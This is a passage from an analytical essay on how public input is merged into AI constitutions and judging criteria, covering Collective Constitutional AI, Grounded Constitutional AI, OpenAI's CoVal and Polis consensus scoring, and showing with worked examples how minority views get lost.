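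The readers had a reason for treating these themes differently, since admitting a flaw is not the same as not lying, while the disability statements do resemble one another. But this means a theme loses weight when readers see one idea in it instead of many. The merging also left a fair amount of repetition, with five of the 75 final rules still mentioning honesty or truth.

The researchers deserve some credit for keeping certain statements apart. They reduced one row of nine statements about the relation between humans and AI to five, combining the ones about ruling and controlling people but leaving "The AI must respect human autonomy" separate. Suppose a patient has decided against an operation and asks what recovery at home will be like. An answer that keeps arguing for the operation doesn't rule or control anyone, so a rule against ruling humans would help little. The autonomy rule gives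 the feedback model a reason to prefer an answer that accepts the decision and describes the recovery. If the researchers had merged autonomy with control, the combined rule would still have covered the topic but probably wouldn't have helped in this case.

### Where the table loses something

In the row on fairness, one contributor wrote that the AI "must be fair and impartial" and another that it "should be fair". The researchers kept the longer wording and noted that it "subsumes" the shorter. The longer wording does include the word "fair", but it may have less support, since people who accept "fair and impartial" presumably also accept "fair", but some who accept "fair" may reject "impartial".

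Suppose a teacher asks whether a dyslexic pupil should have extra time in an exam. One answer recommends extra time because the pupil needs longer to read the questions, and the other recommends the same time for everybody. People who think fairness can require treating people differently would choose the first answer. The word "fair" on its own allows that choice, but "impartial" could push the feedback model towards equal time. The researchers knew of views like this, since one of their own seed statements was that the AI should "prioritize the needs of marginalized communities", but that statement is not among the 75 rules.

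The longer wording had passed the vote on its own, so most participants probably accepted it. The people who lost out are those who would have accepted only the shorter one, and their number is unknown. CIP's *Community Models*, a later account of using the same approach with smaller groups, reports that people easily agree on "be fair" but find it much harder to define what that looks like in an AI's behaviour, and adding "impartial" settles part of that definition.

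In the row on objectivity, a contributor wrote that the AI should "show concern for all but not try to inject its opinion" and always stick with facts. The researchers merged this with a statement about remaining unbiased and stating only proven facts, producing "The AI should stick with facts over opinion". The merged version omits both the concern for all and the word "proven".

Suppose someone whose dog has just died asks whether an earlier visit to the vet would have saved it. Two answers could give the same facts, one bluntly and the other with some sympathy. The original statement favours the sympathetic answer, but the merged one gives no reason to prefer either. The final set has other rules about being kind, accepting all kinds of people and treating everyone equally well. These rules keep part of the original idea, but no rule in the set includes showing concern.

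The researchers could have avoided this loss by splitting the statement about concern, as they did with another statement in the same row. That statement asked the AI to be objective and also to encourage users to look at other sources. They used each half in a different merged sentence, and both halves reached the final rules. They presumably didn't split the statement about concern because its other two parts fitted the row's heading, "Objectivity or lack of bias", and concern did not.

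In the same row, one contributor asked for "both sides of the political spectrum" and another mentioned political disagreement. The researchers merged both with a more general statement, and the merged sentence uses the phrase "all sides of a situation". None of the 75 rules mentions politics.

The "Diversity" row can't be checked from the paper alone. Its merged sentence asks the AI to accept people of different races, ages, religions, sexual orientations and economic backgrounds, and a label gives its sources as statements 1, 2 and 3. But the row contains only two statements, both about asking the user to clarify a question, and the same two appear again in the "Clarification" row below. This is almost certainly a copying error. It matters because minorities have more at stake in this row than in most others. The merged list omits gender and nationality, for instance, and a reader can't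 tell whether a contributor had named them. The original statements should be in the data that Huang and colleagues released, but a reader who finds likely candidates there would still have to work out which three the researchers combined.

### Joining, generalising or keeping one wording

There are three ways to merge statements. Joining puts the contents of several statements into one sentence, usually with "and". Generalising replaces them with something broader or vaguer. The third way is to keep one of the original wordings and drop the rest. Huang and colleagues used all three, but they usually joined statements.

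Joining looks like the most respectful option because it seems to leave nobody out. But a person who dislikes one part of a joined sentence can't accept the whole, so support tends to fall. Suppose 90 per cent of people accept statement A and 80 per cent accept statement B. Then 10 per cent reject A and 20 per cent reject B. If these are entirely different people, 30 per cent reject at least one part, and only 70 per cent accept both. If everyone who rejects A also rejects B, only 20 per cent reject anything, and 80 per cent accept both. In general, for shares *a* and *b*,

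max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) ≤ share accepting both ≤ min(*a*, *b*)

If the two opinions are unrelated, the share is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 per cent. The joined sentence can never have more support than its less popular half, as long as people accept it only when they accept both halves. (Real voters may be more forgiving and approve a sentence because they like most of it.)

| Wording | Example from the merge table | Support if 90% accept A and 80% accept B |
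| --- | --- | --- |
| Joining A and B | "easily understandable and give clear and concise answers" | 70 to 80% |
| Generalising, so that the new sentence asks less than A or B | "oriented towards the good", partly from "only be used as a tool for good" | at least 90% |
| Keeping one wording | "as helpful to the user as possible" | 90% or 80%, as in the vote |

Each further part can lower support for a joined rule again. The longest chain of adjectives in the merge table is "kind, honest, objective and helpful". If 90 per cent of people accept each of the four, between 60 and 90 per cent accept them all. The low end is unlikely for words this popular. It is more likely when the parts are contentious, because a different minority may then object to each part.

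A merged rule also gives the feedback model no help when the rule's parts conflict. The sentence with four adjectives came from three statements, one of which was "The AI should be kind". If a beginner shows the chatbot a weak poem, the kind answer praises the effort and the objective answer lists the faults. The contributor's statement would favour the kind answer, but the merged rule supports either. Honesty, objectivity and helpfulness each come first in at least one other rule in the final set, but no rule lets kindness alone decide between two answers. The closest are rules about being friendly and courteous, and one about being kind "to humanity".

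Generalising has the opposite effect on support. If everyone who accepts A or B also accepts the broader sentence, it has at least as much support as the more popular of the two. But it gives guidance in fewer cases, as with "be careful with medical advice" in the earlier example. "AI should only be used as a tool for good" could be a demand about the people who use AI, such as scammers. The researchers lost that demand when they merged the statement into one about the AI being oriented towards the good, although the final set included a separate rule against scams.

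The gain in support also depends on what the merge makes more general. A merge can make a request less demanding by making it vaguer, or more demanding by removing a limit on when it applies. Changing "both sides of the political spectrum" to "all sides of a situation" extends the request from politics to everything. A person who wants an AI to explain both parties' tax plans may not want it to give both sides on whether the earth is flat. This person would rather have no rule than the merged one, even though it looks like a harmless broadening of their own.

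Specific requests lose the most meaning when they are worded vaguely. When CIP used its method with people re-entering society after long prison terms, their constitution included a rule that the AI should put legal counsel ahead of contact with a parole officer. Therapists employed by parole departments can pass on what clients tell them, so standard advice can put these people at risk. CIP doubts that outside experts would have identified the need. In a sample of 1,000 US adults, perhaps one or two would submit such a statement, and a reader who had never dealt with a parole officer could easily group it with "be helpful" or "be law-abiding".

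Unlike the other methods, keeping one original wording preserves a sentence that people have voted on, but the other writers must then depend on someone else's words. In the row on helpfulness, a contributor wrote that AI should help the human "as much as they possibly can". The researchers paired this with one of their own seed statements, "The AI should be as helpful to the user as possible", and kept the seed's wording, although the label beside it points to the contributor's statement.

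The two sentences mean nearly the same, so little was lost. Still, at least nine of the 75 rules consist of a seed statement or include one, such as the rules against threats and against endorsing torture. Huang and colleagues judged it unlikely that the seeds made a material difference, because there were so many other statements. Participants voted for these seeds, so including them was legitimate. But when a seed and a public statement express the same idea, keeping the public's words would be the better default for a constitution that is supposed to come from the public.

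Because Huang and colleagues merged statements after the vote, they had no support figures for any sentence they wrote. Two statements that each passed the vote could be joined into a rule that would have failed it. The existing votes can't show whether a joined rule would have passed, because so few people saw both statements in any given pair. A second vote would have taken little effort, since only 26 sentences in the table replaced other statements, fewer than the 30 votes participants had to cast before they could add a statement of their own.

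### Rewording the statements for training

Participants had written that the AI should or should not do something, but the training method required instructions for comparing two answers. The researchers therefore rewrote almost every merged sentence to begin "Choose the response that...", and tried to change as little as possible. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* contains the final wordings, and comparing them with the merge table shows further losses.

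| Original statement | After merging | Final rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "should not have the ambition to rule or lead humans" | "never control, rule or lead humans or try to do so" | "least likely to control, rule, or lead humans" |
| "should not wish to eradicate humans" | "or act to eradicate humanity" | "less likely to threaten humanity or act to eradicate humanity" |
| "always identify itself as AI immediately" | "always identify itself as an AI immediately" | "most identifies that the response is coming from an AI" |
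| "should never provide misinformation" | no change | "least intended to provide misinformation" |

Two of these contributors worried about what an AI might want. In the merge, "ambition" became "try" and "wish" became "act", and the rewording then removed "try". If a chatbot tells a user that it would like to govern a country but has no way to do it, the contributor's statement about ambition clearly counts against that answer. Under the final rule, however, a feedback model could reasonably rate the answer as unlikely to lead to anyone being ruled.

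The word "immediately" was still in the merged statement but not in the reworded rule. The final rule no longer distinguishes between wanting a chatbot to identify itself in its first sentence and the weaker demand that it do so eventually.

The researchers kept the misinformation statement separate during the merge, but their rewording then added a condition about intention. A chatbot that repeats a false claim by mistake doesn't intend to misinform anyone, so the rule, read literally, gives the feedback model no reason to mark that answer down, even though the contributor had written "never". The researchers probably borrowed the phrase from Anthropic's own constitution, which has a rule that prefers the response "least intended to build a relationship with the user", and copying the style of a working constitution can also carry over some of its meaning.

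Part of the change from "never" to "least" was unavoidable, because sometimes both answers in a pair break a rule and the feedback model still has to pick the less bad one. But the format allowed firm prohibitions. The rule on self-harm ends with an instruction not to choose responses that show users how to harm themselves, and the rule on unlawful acts has a similar ending. The researchers could have added such an instruction to other rules whose original statements contained "never".

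One statement changed at moderation and again in the rewording. A participant wrote "Never sexually harass". Moderators expanded this to "The AI should never sexually harass users", which is clearer but limits the protection to users. Under the final rule, the chatbot should choose the response "least likely to be viewed as sexual harassment by users", which also leaves users to judge what counts as harassment. If a user asks for help with a suggestive message to a colleague who has told them to stop, the participant's wording arguably protects the colleague, but the final rule does not. Other rules forbid harm to "anyone else", so the chatbot would not necessarily write the message. Each edit looked like a small clarification, but someone reading only the final version would not guess that the original wasn't limited to users.

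In the announcement, Huang and colleagues describe a template they considered that would have avoided most of this. It consisted of a standard instruction to choose the response most consistent with a statement, followed by the public's statement, unmodified. They saw that it would keep their own editing out of the rules, but rejected it because it departed from the style they knew worked. The template would have passed "immediately" and "never" to the feedback model as the contributors wrote them, but it would not have restored "concern for all", which the merge had already removed.

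## Merging by clustering and language model

Two projects from 2026 used language models for much of the merging and published enough detail to show where views are lost. Bell and colleagues, at Duke University, produced a ten-rule constitution from people's written values and the reasons they gave for preferring one chatbot answer to another. Researchers at OpenAI merged criteria for judging answers to particular questions, many of them written by members of the public, and released both the original and merged criteria.

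### Rules inferred from people's choices

Bell and colleagues extended a method that reverses Anthropic's procedure. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) starts with choices people have made between pairs of answers and looks for written rules that would predict those choices. A language model reads each pair separately, along with the person's choice, and proposes rules that could explain it, such as "select the more polite output". Because the model sees only one pair at a time, it often proposes the same rule again, so a program embeds the proposals, sorts them into a fixed number of clusters and keeps one random rule from each.

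A language model then applies each remaining rule to the pairs. The program discards rules that are relevant to fewer than 10 per cent of the pairs and ranks the rest by their number of correct predictions minus incorrect ones.

The random pick is crude, but it gives rare wordings a chance. If 15 of the 100 rules in a cluster mention people who cannot see a doctor, there is a 15 per cent chance that one of them will represent the cluster. The filter puts minorities at a greater disadvantage. Parole officers would almost never be the subject of a tenth of the conversations in a chatbot dataset, so a rule about them would fail even if it predicted every relevant choice. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* refines the method and lowers the cut-off to between 2 and 4 per cent, which is probably still too high for that rule.

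The ranking can also remove a minority's rule even when the program makes no mistakes in merging. Findeis and colleagues applied their method separately to two groups from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people rated conversations with chatbots. The first group supplied 30 comparisons, and its rules favoured concise answers. The second supplied 80, and its rules often favoured more detailed descriptions. Each group's constitution predicted that group's choices well and the other group's poorly. If the researchers had pooled the comparisons and the groups had disagreed every time, a rule favouring concise answers would have been right 30 times and wrong 80 times, and the program would have dropped it for its score of −50.

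Findeis and colleagues also tested their method without merging. Predictions got worse on two of four test datasets and better on the other two. One improvement came on a dataset where they had reversed people's real choices, so that the correct rules went against the model's usual tendencies. They suggest that repeating a rule may help when a model tends not to follow it. If so, merging could weaken minority positions that a model has learned to treat as wrong. The evidence is mixed, though, because the model did better with merging on a small invented dataset with reversed choices.

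### From written reasons to candidate rules

Bell and colleagues call their extension Grounded Constitutional AI. Its first source is HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people compared two answers and explained their preference. The second is PRISM's opening survey, in which people described how an AI should behave regardless of its task.

Annotators' written explanations can reveal motives that their choices alone don't. In one HelpSteer2 conversation, a user types the nonsense sentence "I have a flurk in my glooben!" and two polite replies ask what it means. The annotator preferred the longer reply. From that choice, a language model might infer a rule favouring detail. But the annotator had written that the shorter reply seemed a little snarky, and dismissive because it asked the user to rephrase "in English". Unusual motives are probably even harder for a language model to guess than common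 ones, so starting from written reasons should help minorities.

A language model first splits and rewrites each text into short candidate rules, and this step can lose a request before any merging begins. In an example published by Bell and colleagues, a participant wanted the AI to be friendly and uplifting, to avoid vile or unethical responses, to remember past conversations and to "always be respectful". The model returned three rules and left out respect. The omission did little harm because the final constitution has a rule about being respectful, but a request that only one person had made would have disappeared.

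The model also has instructions to generalise. For the HelpSteer2 explanations, it must not refer to specific things the person discussed. That makes sense for a remark about one chatbot answer, which would be useless as a rule if it still mentioned details such as flurks. But the prompt gives the model no way to tell an incidental detail from a condition the person cares about.

### Two thresholds that must be distances

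A program then embeds the candidates and groups them. Bell and colleagues report a "similarity threshold" of 0.42 for this step. Near the end, they remove the remaining repeats with a "lower similarity threshold" of 0.3, which they call conservative because it merges only near-identical rules.

The description makes sense only if 0.42 and 0.3 are cosine distances, where distance is 1 minus similarity. The first round then merges at a similarity of about 0.58 and the last at about 0.70. If the numbers were similarities, the second round would merge more freely than the first, because more pairs have a similarity above 0.3 than above 0.42. A developer who copied 0.3 into a program that expects similarities would merge a large share of all the rules on a topic, and perhaps rules on different topics too.

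Even 0.70 may not mean "near-identical", because the right threshold depends on the embedding model, as Cao's results showed. Bell and colleagues nevertheless write that the choice of model isn't critical if performance is comparable.

(For the PRISM statements, they first used proportionally fair clustering, a method designed to keep groups of contributors represented, and applied the threshold afterwards.)

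### Why the centre of a cluster loses its edges

For each cluster, the program calculates the mean of the embeddings and picks the five candidates closest to it. A language model summarises those five as one rule. Bell and colleagues chose this over picking one at random because five wordings should represent more of the cluster than one does. The five do capture small differences in wording, but because they are the closest to the centre, they are also the least likely to include an exception.

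The earlier medical example shows how this happens. Its 100 statements had invented embeddings of (5, 0) for "be careful", (4, 3) for "never" and (4, −3) for the statement about people who cannot see a doctor. At a similarity threshold of 0.58, average linkage puts all 100 statements in one cluster with a mean of (4.6, 0.3).

| Statement | Contributors | Distance from the mean | Among the five closest? |
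| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Be careful with medical advice" | 60 | 0.5 | All five |
| "Never give medical advice" | 25 | 2.8 | None |
| "Give medical advice to people who cannot see a doctor" | 15 | 3.4 | None |

The language model would receive five versions of "be careful" and summarise them accurately. It could not report the disagreement, because it would not receive any of the other 40 statements. A statement picked at random would have a 40 per cent chance of being one of those 40.

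Bell and colleagues tried summarising whole clusters. Some of the rules from large clusters were too long and "simply enumerated the details" of the individual statements. These rules were clumsy, but they included any exceptions people had written. A developer could keep the long version for checking, even if the final rule has to be shorter.

An exception could be lost even if it were among the central five. The summarising prompt has an instruction to find the general idea, followed by "Do not highlight contextual details". A model following this instruction would probably drop "to people who cannot see a doctor" as a contextual detail.

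### Tightness as a stand-in for consensus

The developers then have to choose among the summaries. The HelpSteer2 rules can be scored by how well they predict people's choices, but the PRISM statements come with no choices to predict. Bell and colleagues therefore rank the PRISM clusters by tightness, using the mean squared distance

MSD = (1/*m*) Σ |*x*ᵢ − *c*|²

where *m* is the number of statements in the cluster, *x*ᵢ are their embeddings and *c* is the mean of those embeddings. A low MSD means that the statements lie close together, and the clusters with the lowest values supply rules. Bell and colleagues describe this as a "soft proxy for consensus".

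Tightness is a reasonable sign that the people in a cluster mean the same thing, but it doesn't measure how many there are, because the formula divides by *m*. Three people who write the same sentence have an MSD of 0, the best possible score. Sixty people who ask in their own words for an AI to admit uncertainty will have a higher MSD and so rank lower. The score also leaves out everyone outside the cluster, who might support the rule or hate it. A small campaign group repeating a slogan would therefore rank above a minority whose members each describe their own experience.

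Tightness can even be highest where people disagree. In the earlier table of invented embeddings, "give medical advice" was (8, 4, 1), its paraphrase "answer people's health questions" was (4, 8, 1), and "do not give medical advice" was (8, 4, −1). With each vector scaled to length 1, the statement and its paraphrase have an MSD of 8/81, or about 0.10. The statement and its opposite have an MSD of 1/81, or about 0.01, so this measure rates the contradictory pair as eight times tighter than the pair that agrees.

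The score for HelpSteer2 rules has a different bias. It usually ranks exceptions for rare situations below mediocre rules about common ones. The score is the number of correct predictions divided by the sum of 9 and the number of relevant comparisons. The added 9 keeps a rule from winning because of one lucky prediction. But a rule that is right in all ten comparisons where it applies scores 10/19, or 53 per cent, while a rule that is right in 300 of 500 scores 300/509, or 59 per cent.

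### What the ten rules kept

The clustering produced 622 clusters, but the published constitution has ten rules, five from each source. Bell and colleagues chose ten to make the constitution easy to evaluate and say that a real one might need many more. Even in this short list, their scoring left two overlapping rules, one to offer factual and accurate information and another to avoid false or harmful information. None of the ten mentions privacy, even though Bell and colleagues explained their need for PRISM by quoting a participant who named user privacy among the most important principles.

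General wording also leaves more decisions to the model that applies the rules. One of the ten rules requires the AI to act impartially and uphold "ethical standards", without naming any. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* used rules from the Findeis method to measure how much such decisions depend on the model. When two language models both considered a rule relevant, they agreed on which answer it favoured about 72 per cent of the time. When one model applied the same rule twice, its two results matched about 80 per cent of the time.

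A bad merge is hard to detect from its results because the same rule already gives different results in about a fifth of cases. If a developer applied the original rule and the merged one to the same pairs of answers and counted the differences, a lost exception that affects one case in a hundred would not be noticeable in the total. The developer would have to test the exception directly, with questions from people who cannot see a doctor.

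The wording of the rules does affect the chatbot. Bell and colleagues trained one copy of a small model on their ten rules and another on ten rules from their replication of the Findeis method, then gave both 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. The first copy made harmful or violent suggestions in 11 per cent of its replies and the second in 37 per cent, although the two did about equally well on standard tests of knowledge and social bias.

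### What the preference survey measured

Bell and colleagues showed the two constitutions to 51 people in the United States. For their own use, 41 preferred the new one and ten preferred the baseline. For governing AI across the country, 40 preferred the new one, ten preferred the baseline, and one had no preference. About 80 per cent preferred the new constitution on each question, which is a clear result even for a small survey.

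The reason for their preference is less clear. The baseline constitution came only from HelpSteer2, and nearly all its rules concern clear, detailed or helpful answers. The new one also drew on PRISM, where words about fairness appear in 11.5 per cent of the texts, compared with 0.7 per cent in HelpSteer2. All 70 survey responses that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured the new constitution. People may have liked its wider range of topics, which came from adding a second source, not from how the program merged statements.

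Another 50 people rated single rules from both constitutions without seeing the full lists. They showed no significant preference for either set, except that the baseline rules scored slightly higher on fairness. Bell and colleagues conclude that people judge a constitution as a whole. This is a good argument for letting people vote on complete drafts, since someone who sees only single rules can't notice what is missing.

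Personal agreement with the individual rules averaged more than 4.4 out of 5 for both sets. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) gives a reason to discount such figures: most people, when asked, agree with abstract principles, even ones they have never seriously considered. Few would oppose a rule about giving "helpful, relevant information", so their agreement is weak evidence that the merged rule still expresses what its contributors wanted. Bell and colleagues also recruited the raters separately from those contributors.

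Bell and colleagues want the people affected to ratify the result, and they do not present the survey as approval. Their method has no ratification step, and they leave the design of a fair one to future work.

### CoVal: the same preferences before and after merging

Readers can compare what people submitted with what remained after the merge, because OpenAI released its criteria in two versions. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) worked with about 1,000 people from 19 countries whom OpenAI had recruited for its 2025 exercise on its own rule document. Participants considered up to 20 questions to a chatbot. For each question, they ranked four answers and then rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). They could also write and rate their own criteria.

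CoVal is not a constitution, because each criterion applies to only one question, but the merging task is much the same. Language models first removed criteria that they judged unclear, irrelevant or impossible to apply. One published example of a contradictory criterion is "be neutral and take a position on one side", though its writer may have wanted a fair account of both sides followed by a verdict.

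About 15,000 criteria for 986 questions survived this cleaning. They make up CoVal-full, with an average of 15.4 criteria per question. To produce the smaller version, CoVal-core, a language model and human reviewers carried out three further steps:

1. They rewrote criteria with negative ratings as positive ones, so that "hints that poor people are lazy" became an instruction not to imply it.
2. They merged criteria that repeated one another and adjusted the scores.
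3. They selected up to four criteria with the highest average ratings, provided that these were compatible and did not repeat the same idea.

About 95 per cent of questions ended up with four core criteria, and the rest with two or three. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core "often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives in our participant pool".

### Thirteen criteria about universal basic income

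One question was whether a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would help the US economy. CoVal-full has 13 criteria for this question and CoVal-core has four. OpenAI doesn't say which of the 13 went into each of the four, but the wording makes most of the matches fairly obvious.

| Core criterion, shortened | Original criteria that it seems to replace | Main change |
| --- | --- | --- |
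| Cite evidence from real trials and academic studies | Four, about data, past examples and other countries | Little beyond shortening |
| Give pros and cons so that users can form their own conclusion | Two, about covering both sides | One original had the response reach "its conclusion" |
| Do not imply that less well-off people are lazy | One, with a negative average rating | Rewritten as a positive instruction |
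| Discuss effects on work, including payments that cover only subsistence | Two, about incentives and a basic payment | Joined into one sentence |
| None | Three: stay neutral unless the evidence is overwhelming; explain where the idea came from; avoid outcomes unrelated to the economy | Absent |
| None | One, with a negative average rating: take a clear, one-sided stance | Absent, or absorbed into the criterion about pros and cons |

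The merge worked well in some cases. Four criteria about evidence overlapped, and one sentence covers them all. One participant suggested a payment that would keep people from starving but not cover all their bills, so that they still had a reason to work. This idea survived as part of a longer criterion, so merging can preserve an unusual point when it fits a popular topic.

The criterion about neutrality did worse. It would have the chatbot stay neutral "unless there is overwhelming evidence" one way or the other. If a dozen large trials all found that a basic income sharply reduced employment, the better answer under this criterion would say so plainly and draw the conclusion. The core would still allow an answer that listed pros and cons and left the conclusion to the user, however strong the evidence was. A person who overlooks the exception will mistake the two for duplicates.

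The averaging hides another group. The criterion in favour of a clear stance had a negative average, which doesn't mean that everyone disliked it. Suppose 11 people rated it −6 and five rated it 8. The average is (−66 + 40)/16, or about −1.6. After the rewrite into positive form, the criterion becomes "do not take a one-sided stance", with a score of 1.6. Five people who felt strongly in favour now count towards a score for the opposite instruction. (These ratings are invented, but the real ones are in the released data.)

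### When both sides of a conflict disappear

Core criteria have to be compatible, so the selection can remove a disagreement entirely. In another example, a manager asks how to avoid hiring women for leadership roles without getting sued. On average, participants favoured both a clear moral objection and a neutral tone that does not scold the user. Neither criterion is in the core, which contains a legal warning, the business case for women in leadership, a challenge to stereotypes and a ban on encouraging men-only advertisements. Someone who reads only the core would not know that participants had split over whether to condemn the request.

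The same merge made one demand stronger. Participants had wanted the chatbot to avoid "endorsing or repeating" sexist stereotypes, but the core criterion requires it to challenge them. A short refusal that never discusses women's emotions satisfies the original demand but fails the core criterion.

A third question was about the economic advantages of polygyny (marriage between one man and several women) in rural Senegal. One criterion called for Islamic context, and another called for no moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it. The core includes neither, but one of its four items is a suggestion to use simple analogies. Two criteria about women, one of which mentioned "patriarchal power dynamics", seem to have been reduced to an instruction to mention gender equality.

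Few if any of the raters can have known rural Senegal. The dataset's Hugging Face page lists ten other countries that account for 993 of the 1,012 participants, so at most 19 lived in Senegal. Each question had only about 17 raters on average. The local view may therefore have been missing before the merging began.

Compatibility is also a judgement, and the language model can get it wrong. A parent asks for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". Under the core criteria, the chatbot should avoid expressing personal opinions but also affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many people would agree with the second criterion, but following both is hard. Hitzig and colleagues warn that decisions about what is redundant or conflicting can reflect the quirks of the language models that make them. They used human review to reduce this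 risk.

### Criteria with only one rater

Participants never saw one another's written criteria, so each of these has a rating only from its author. If everyone who answered a question saw the same six ready-made criteria, about nine of the 15 criteria for an average question have a single rating. A criterion that everyone would have welcomed can therefore have the same score as one that only its author wanted. CoVal shows which wordings disappeared, but not whether the views behind these single-rating criteria were minority positions.

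The scoring formula for CoVal-full gives such criteria considerable weight. A criterion that an answer satisfies contributes

average rating × *n*^(1/4)

to the answer's score, where *n* is the number of people who rated it. Sixteen raters give a weight of 2, since 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16, and one rater gives a weight of 1. A criterion that its author rated 10 therefore counts as much as one that 16 people rated 5 on average. This protects lone voices, at the price of letting one enthusiastic person match 16 moderate ones.

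CoVal-core drops these weights. An answer's score is the share of the core criteria that it satisfies, so criteria outside the core don't affect it. Selecting criteria by average rating could still favour lone writers, because a person who rates their own idea 10 gives it a perfect average. But Hitzig and colleagues don't say how they adjust scores after a merge, so it is unclear whether the neutrality criterion was left out because of its rating or because the language model treated it as a duplicate.

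### Predicting the average ranking

Hitzig and colleagues tested CoVal-full and CoVal-core on new answers to 140 of the questions. They recruited 982 people, 685 of whom had taken part before. Each participant ranked three answers per question. The researchers averaged the rankings and checked how often the criteria put a pair of answers in the same order as the crowd did. CoVal-full matched the crowd on 75 per cent of pairs and CoVal-core on 76 per cent, a difference of about four pairs out of 420. The two versions agreed with each other on about 90 per cent of pairs.

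The best evidence for merging by language model is that four criteria predicted the average ranking as well as 15 did. People can also read and debate four criteria much more easily. If a developer only wants to know which answer a crowd will like best on average, most of the removed text seems to have been unnecessary.

But an average ranking cannot reveal the loss of a minority position. Suppose 85 of 100 people prefer a balanced answer about basic income and 15 prefer one that takes a stance. The average ranking puts the balanced answer first. A core that contains only the majority's criterion predicts this ranking perfectly but is wrong about all 15 people in the minority. Adding the minority's criterion could not improve the score and might lower it.

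The choice of answers made such a loss even harder to see. The three answers to each question were the one the crowd had ranked highest in the original study, a rewrite of it guided by CoVal-full, and a rewrite of it for general helpfulness. People who had disliked the top-ranked answer because of its stance probably had nothing better to choose.

The original study offered a wider choice of four answers, which a language model had written from different points of view. CoVal-full matched the crowd's ranking on 61% of pairs and CoVal-core on 58%. We would expect such a gap if the core lost information that matters mainly when answers take opposing positions. But this is weak evidence, because the gap is small and the criteria came from the same people who ranked the answers.

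Results for individuals would be more useful. In the follow-up study, both versions correctly predicted a person's choice between two answers a little over 60 per cent of the time. Some of the errors must be noise, since people are inconsistent and many of the answers were similar. Others may come from people whose choices the core consistently mispredicts, but an overall percentage can't separate the two.

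Other researchers could look for those people, because OpenAI has released each participant's ratings of the full criteria, along with their original rankings and demographic details. For the core, the release contains only the final sentences, without scores or links to the criteria behind them. The Hugging Face page warns that there are "many plausible cores" and that the method can produce ones that "drift from the data". A reader has to guess a core criterion's sources from its wording to find out where it drifted.

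## Choosing which statements become rules

Hitzig and colleagues selected the CoVal-core criteria by average rating, and a high average can hide a group of people who strongly object. For the 2023 public constitution, Huang and colleagues scored statements by group-aware consensus, which measures agreement separately in each opinion group. They did this before the three readers began merging, so the scores determined which statements the readers had available.

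### Group-aware consensus

Polis forms opinion groups from the votes alone. It turns each participant's votes into a row of numbers, such as 1 for "agree", −1 for "disagree" and 0 for "pass". Principal components analysis then finds the combination of statements on which people's votes differ most, and a second combination that varies independently of the first. Each person's scores on these two combinations give their position on a map. K-means clustering places a few centres on the map, assigns everyone to the nearest centre, and moves each centre to the average position of its people. It repeats the last two steps until nobody changes group. In 2023 this produced two opinion groups.

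The score of a statement *s* is the product of its support in each group:

GAC(*s*) = P(agree | group 1, *s*) × P(agree | group 2, *s*) × ...

Each factor is the estimated probability that a random member of the group votes "agree". The score is 0 if nobody in one of the groups agrees and 1 if everybody in every group does. Across the 275 statements, the score ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70.

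The published chart of the groups shows 708 people in one and 386 in the other, or 1,094 in total. The paper gives 1,002 participants, and Huang and colleagues don't explain the difference. The average number of votes suggests that 1,127 people voted before the researchers removed invalid participants. The 1,094 may be those with enough votes for Polis to place them on the map. If so, at least 92 people whom the researchers later removed helped to shape the groups. This explanation is a guess, and it would matter mainly for statements close to the cut-off.

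Multiplying the groups' agreement rates protects a group whose members dissent together. Suppose 95 per cent of the larger group and 40 per cent of the smaller one agree with one statement, while 75 per cent of each group agree with a second. The first has slightly more support overall, 76 per cent against 75, but its group-aware consensus is only 0.38, compared with 0.56 for the second.

*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) treats the Polis approach as a form of bridging, which means favouring statements that people in different groups approve. Some evidence suggests that bridging works better than counting votes. In *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026) used Remesh discussions about protest. Remesh is a platform where people answer questions in their own words and vote on one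 another's answers. Their bridging method ranked each answer by its approval in the political group that liked it least. They then counted the people who approved of none of the selected answers.

On the two most divisive questions, choosing the most popular answers did about as badly as choosing at random, or worse. Bridging consistently did better than popularity, though it usually left more people with nothing they approved of than methods that aim for proportional representation did. Many of the votes were a program's predictions, but the findings held on a second dataset with complete votes.

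Choosing the most popular answers worked badly partly because much the same people approved them. A developer who makes a short list this way can fill it with versions of one idea, unless somebody merges them first.

### Which minorities the score protects

Huang and colleagues set the cut-off at a score of about 0.723. Suppose 120 of the 1,094 people, or 11 per cent, object to a statement that everyone else accepts. Whether they can keep it from becoming a rule depends on which opinion groups they belong to.

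| Where the 120 objectors are | Agreement in the larger group | Agreement in the smaller group | Score | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spread evenly | 89% | 89% | 0.79 | Passes |
| All in the larger group | 83% | 100% | 0.83 | Passes |
| All in the smaller group | 100% | 69% | 0.69 | Fails |

A minority spread across the groups gets no special protection, and most minorities are probably spread out this way. The map shows only the two largest patterns of disagreement. People who have been in prison, for example, may vote like everyone else on honesty and racism and differ only on a few statements about police and parole. Those differences are too few to make them a separate group, so Polis averages their votes with those of the other people in the groups it does find.

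The protection also gives the smaller group only the power to block a rule. If everyone in that group wants a rule and 60 per cent of the larger group agree, the statement scores 0.60 and fails. A statement can fail even if nobody opposes it, because a "pass" vote lowers the probability of agreement as much as a "disagree" does. A person who knows nothing about parole officers, for example, might sensibly vote "pass" on a statement about them. Rules that matter a great deal to a few people and not at all to the rest will therefore rarely be adopted.

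### Where the cut-off came from

With two opinion groups, a score of 0.723 corresponds to 85 per cent agreement in each, since 0.85 × 0.85 is 0.7225. With three groups, 85 per cent agreement in each scores only 0.61. To reach 0.723, a statement would need about 90 per cent agreement in each of three groups, or 92 per cent in each of four. A developer who copied the number into a project with more groups would unintentionally set a stricter test. Taking the square root for two groups, the cube root for three and so on would make the scores comparable.

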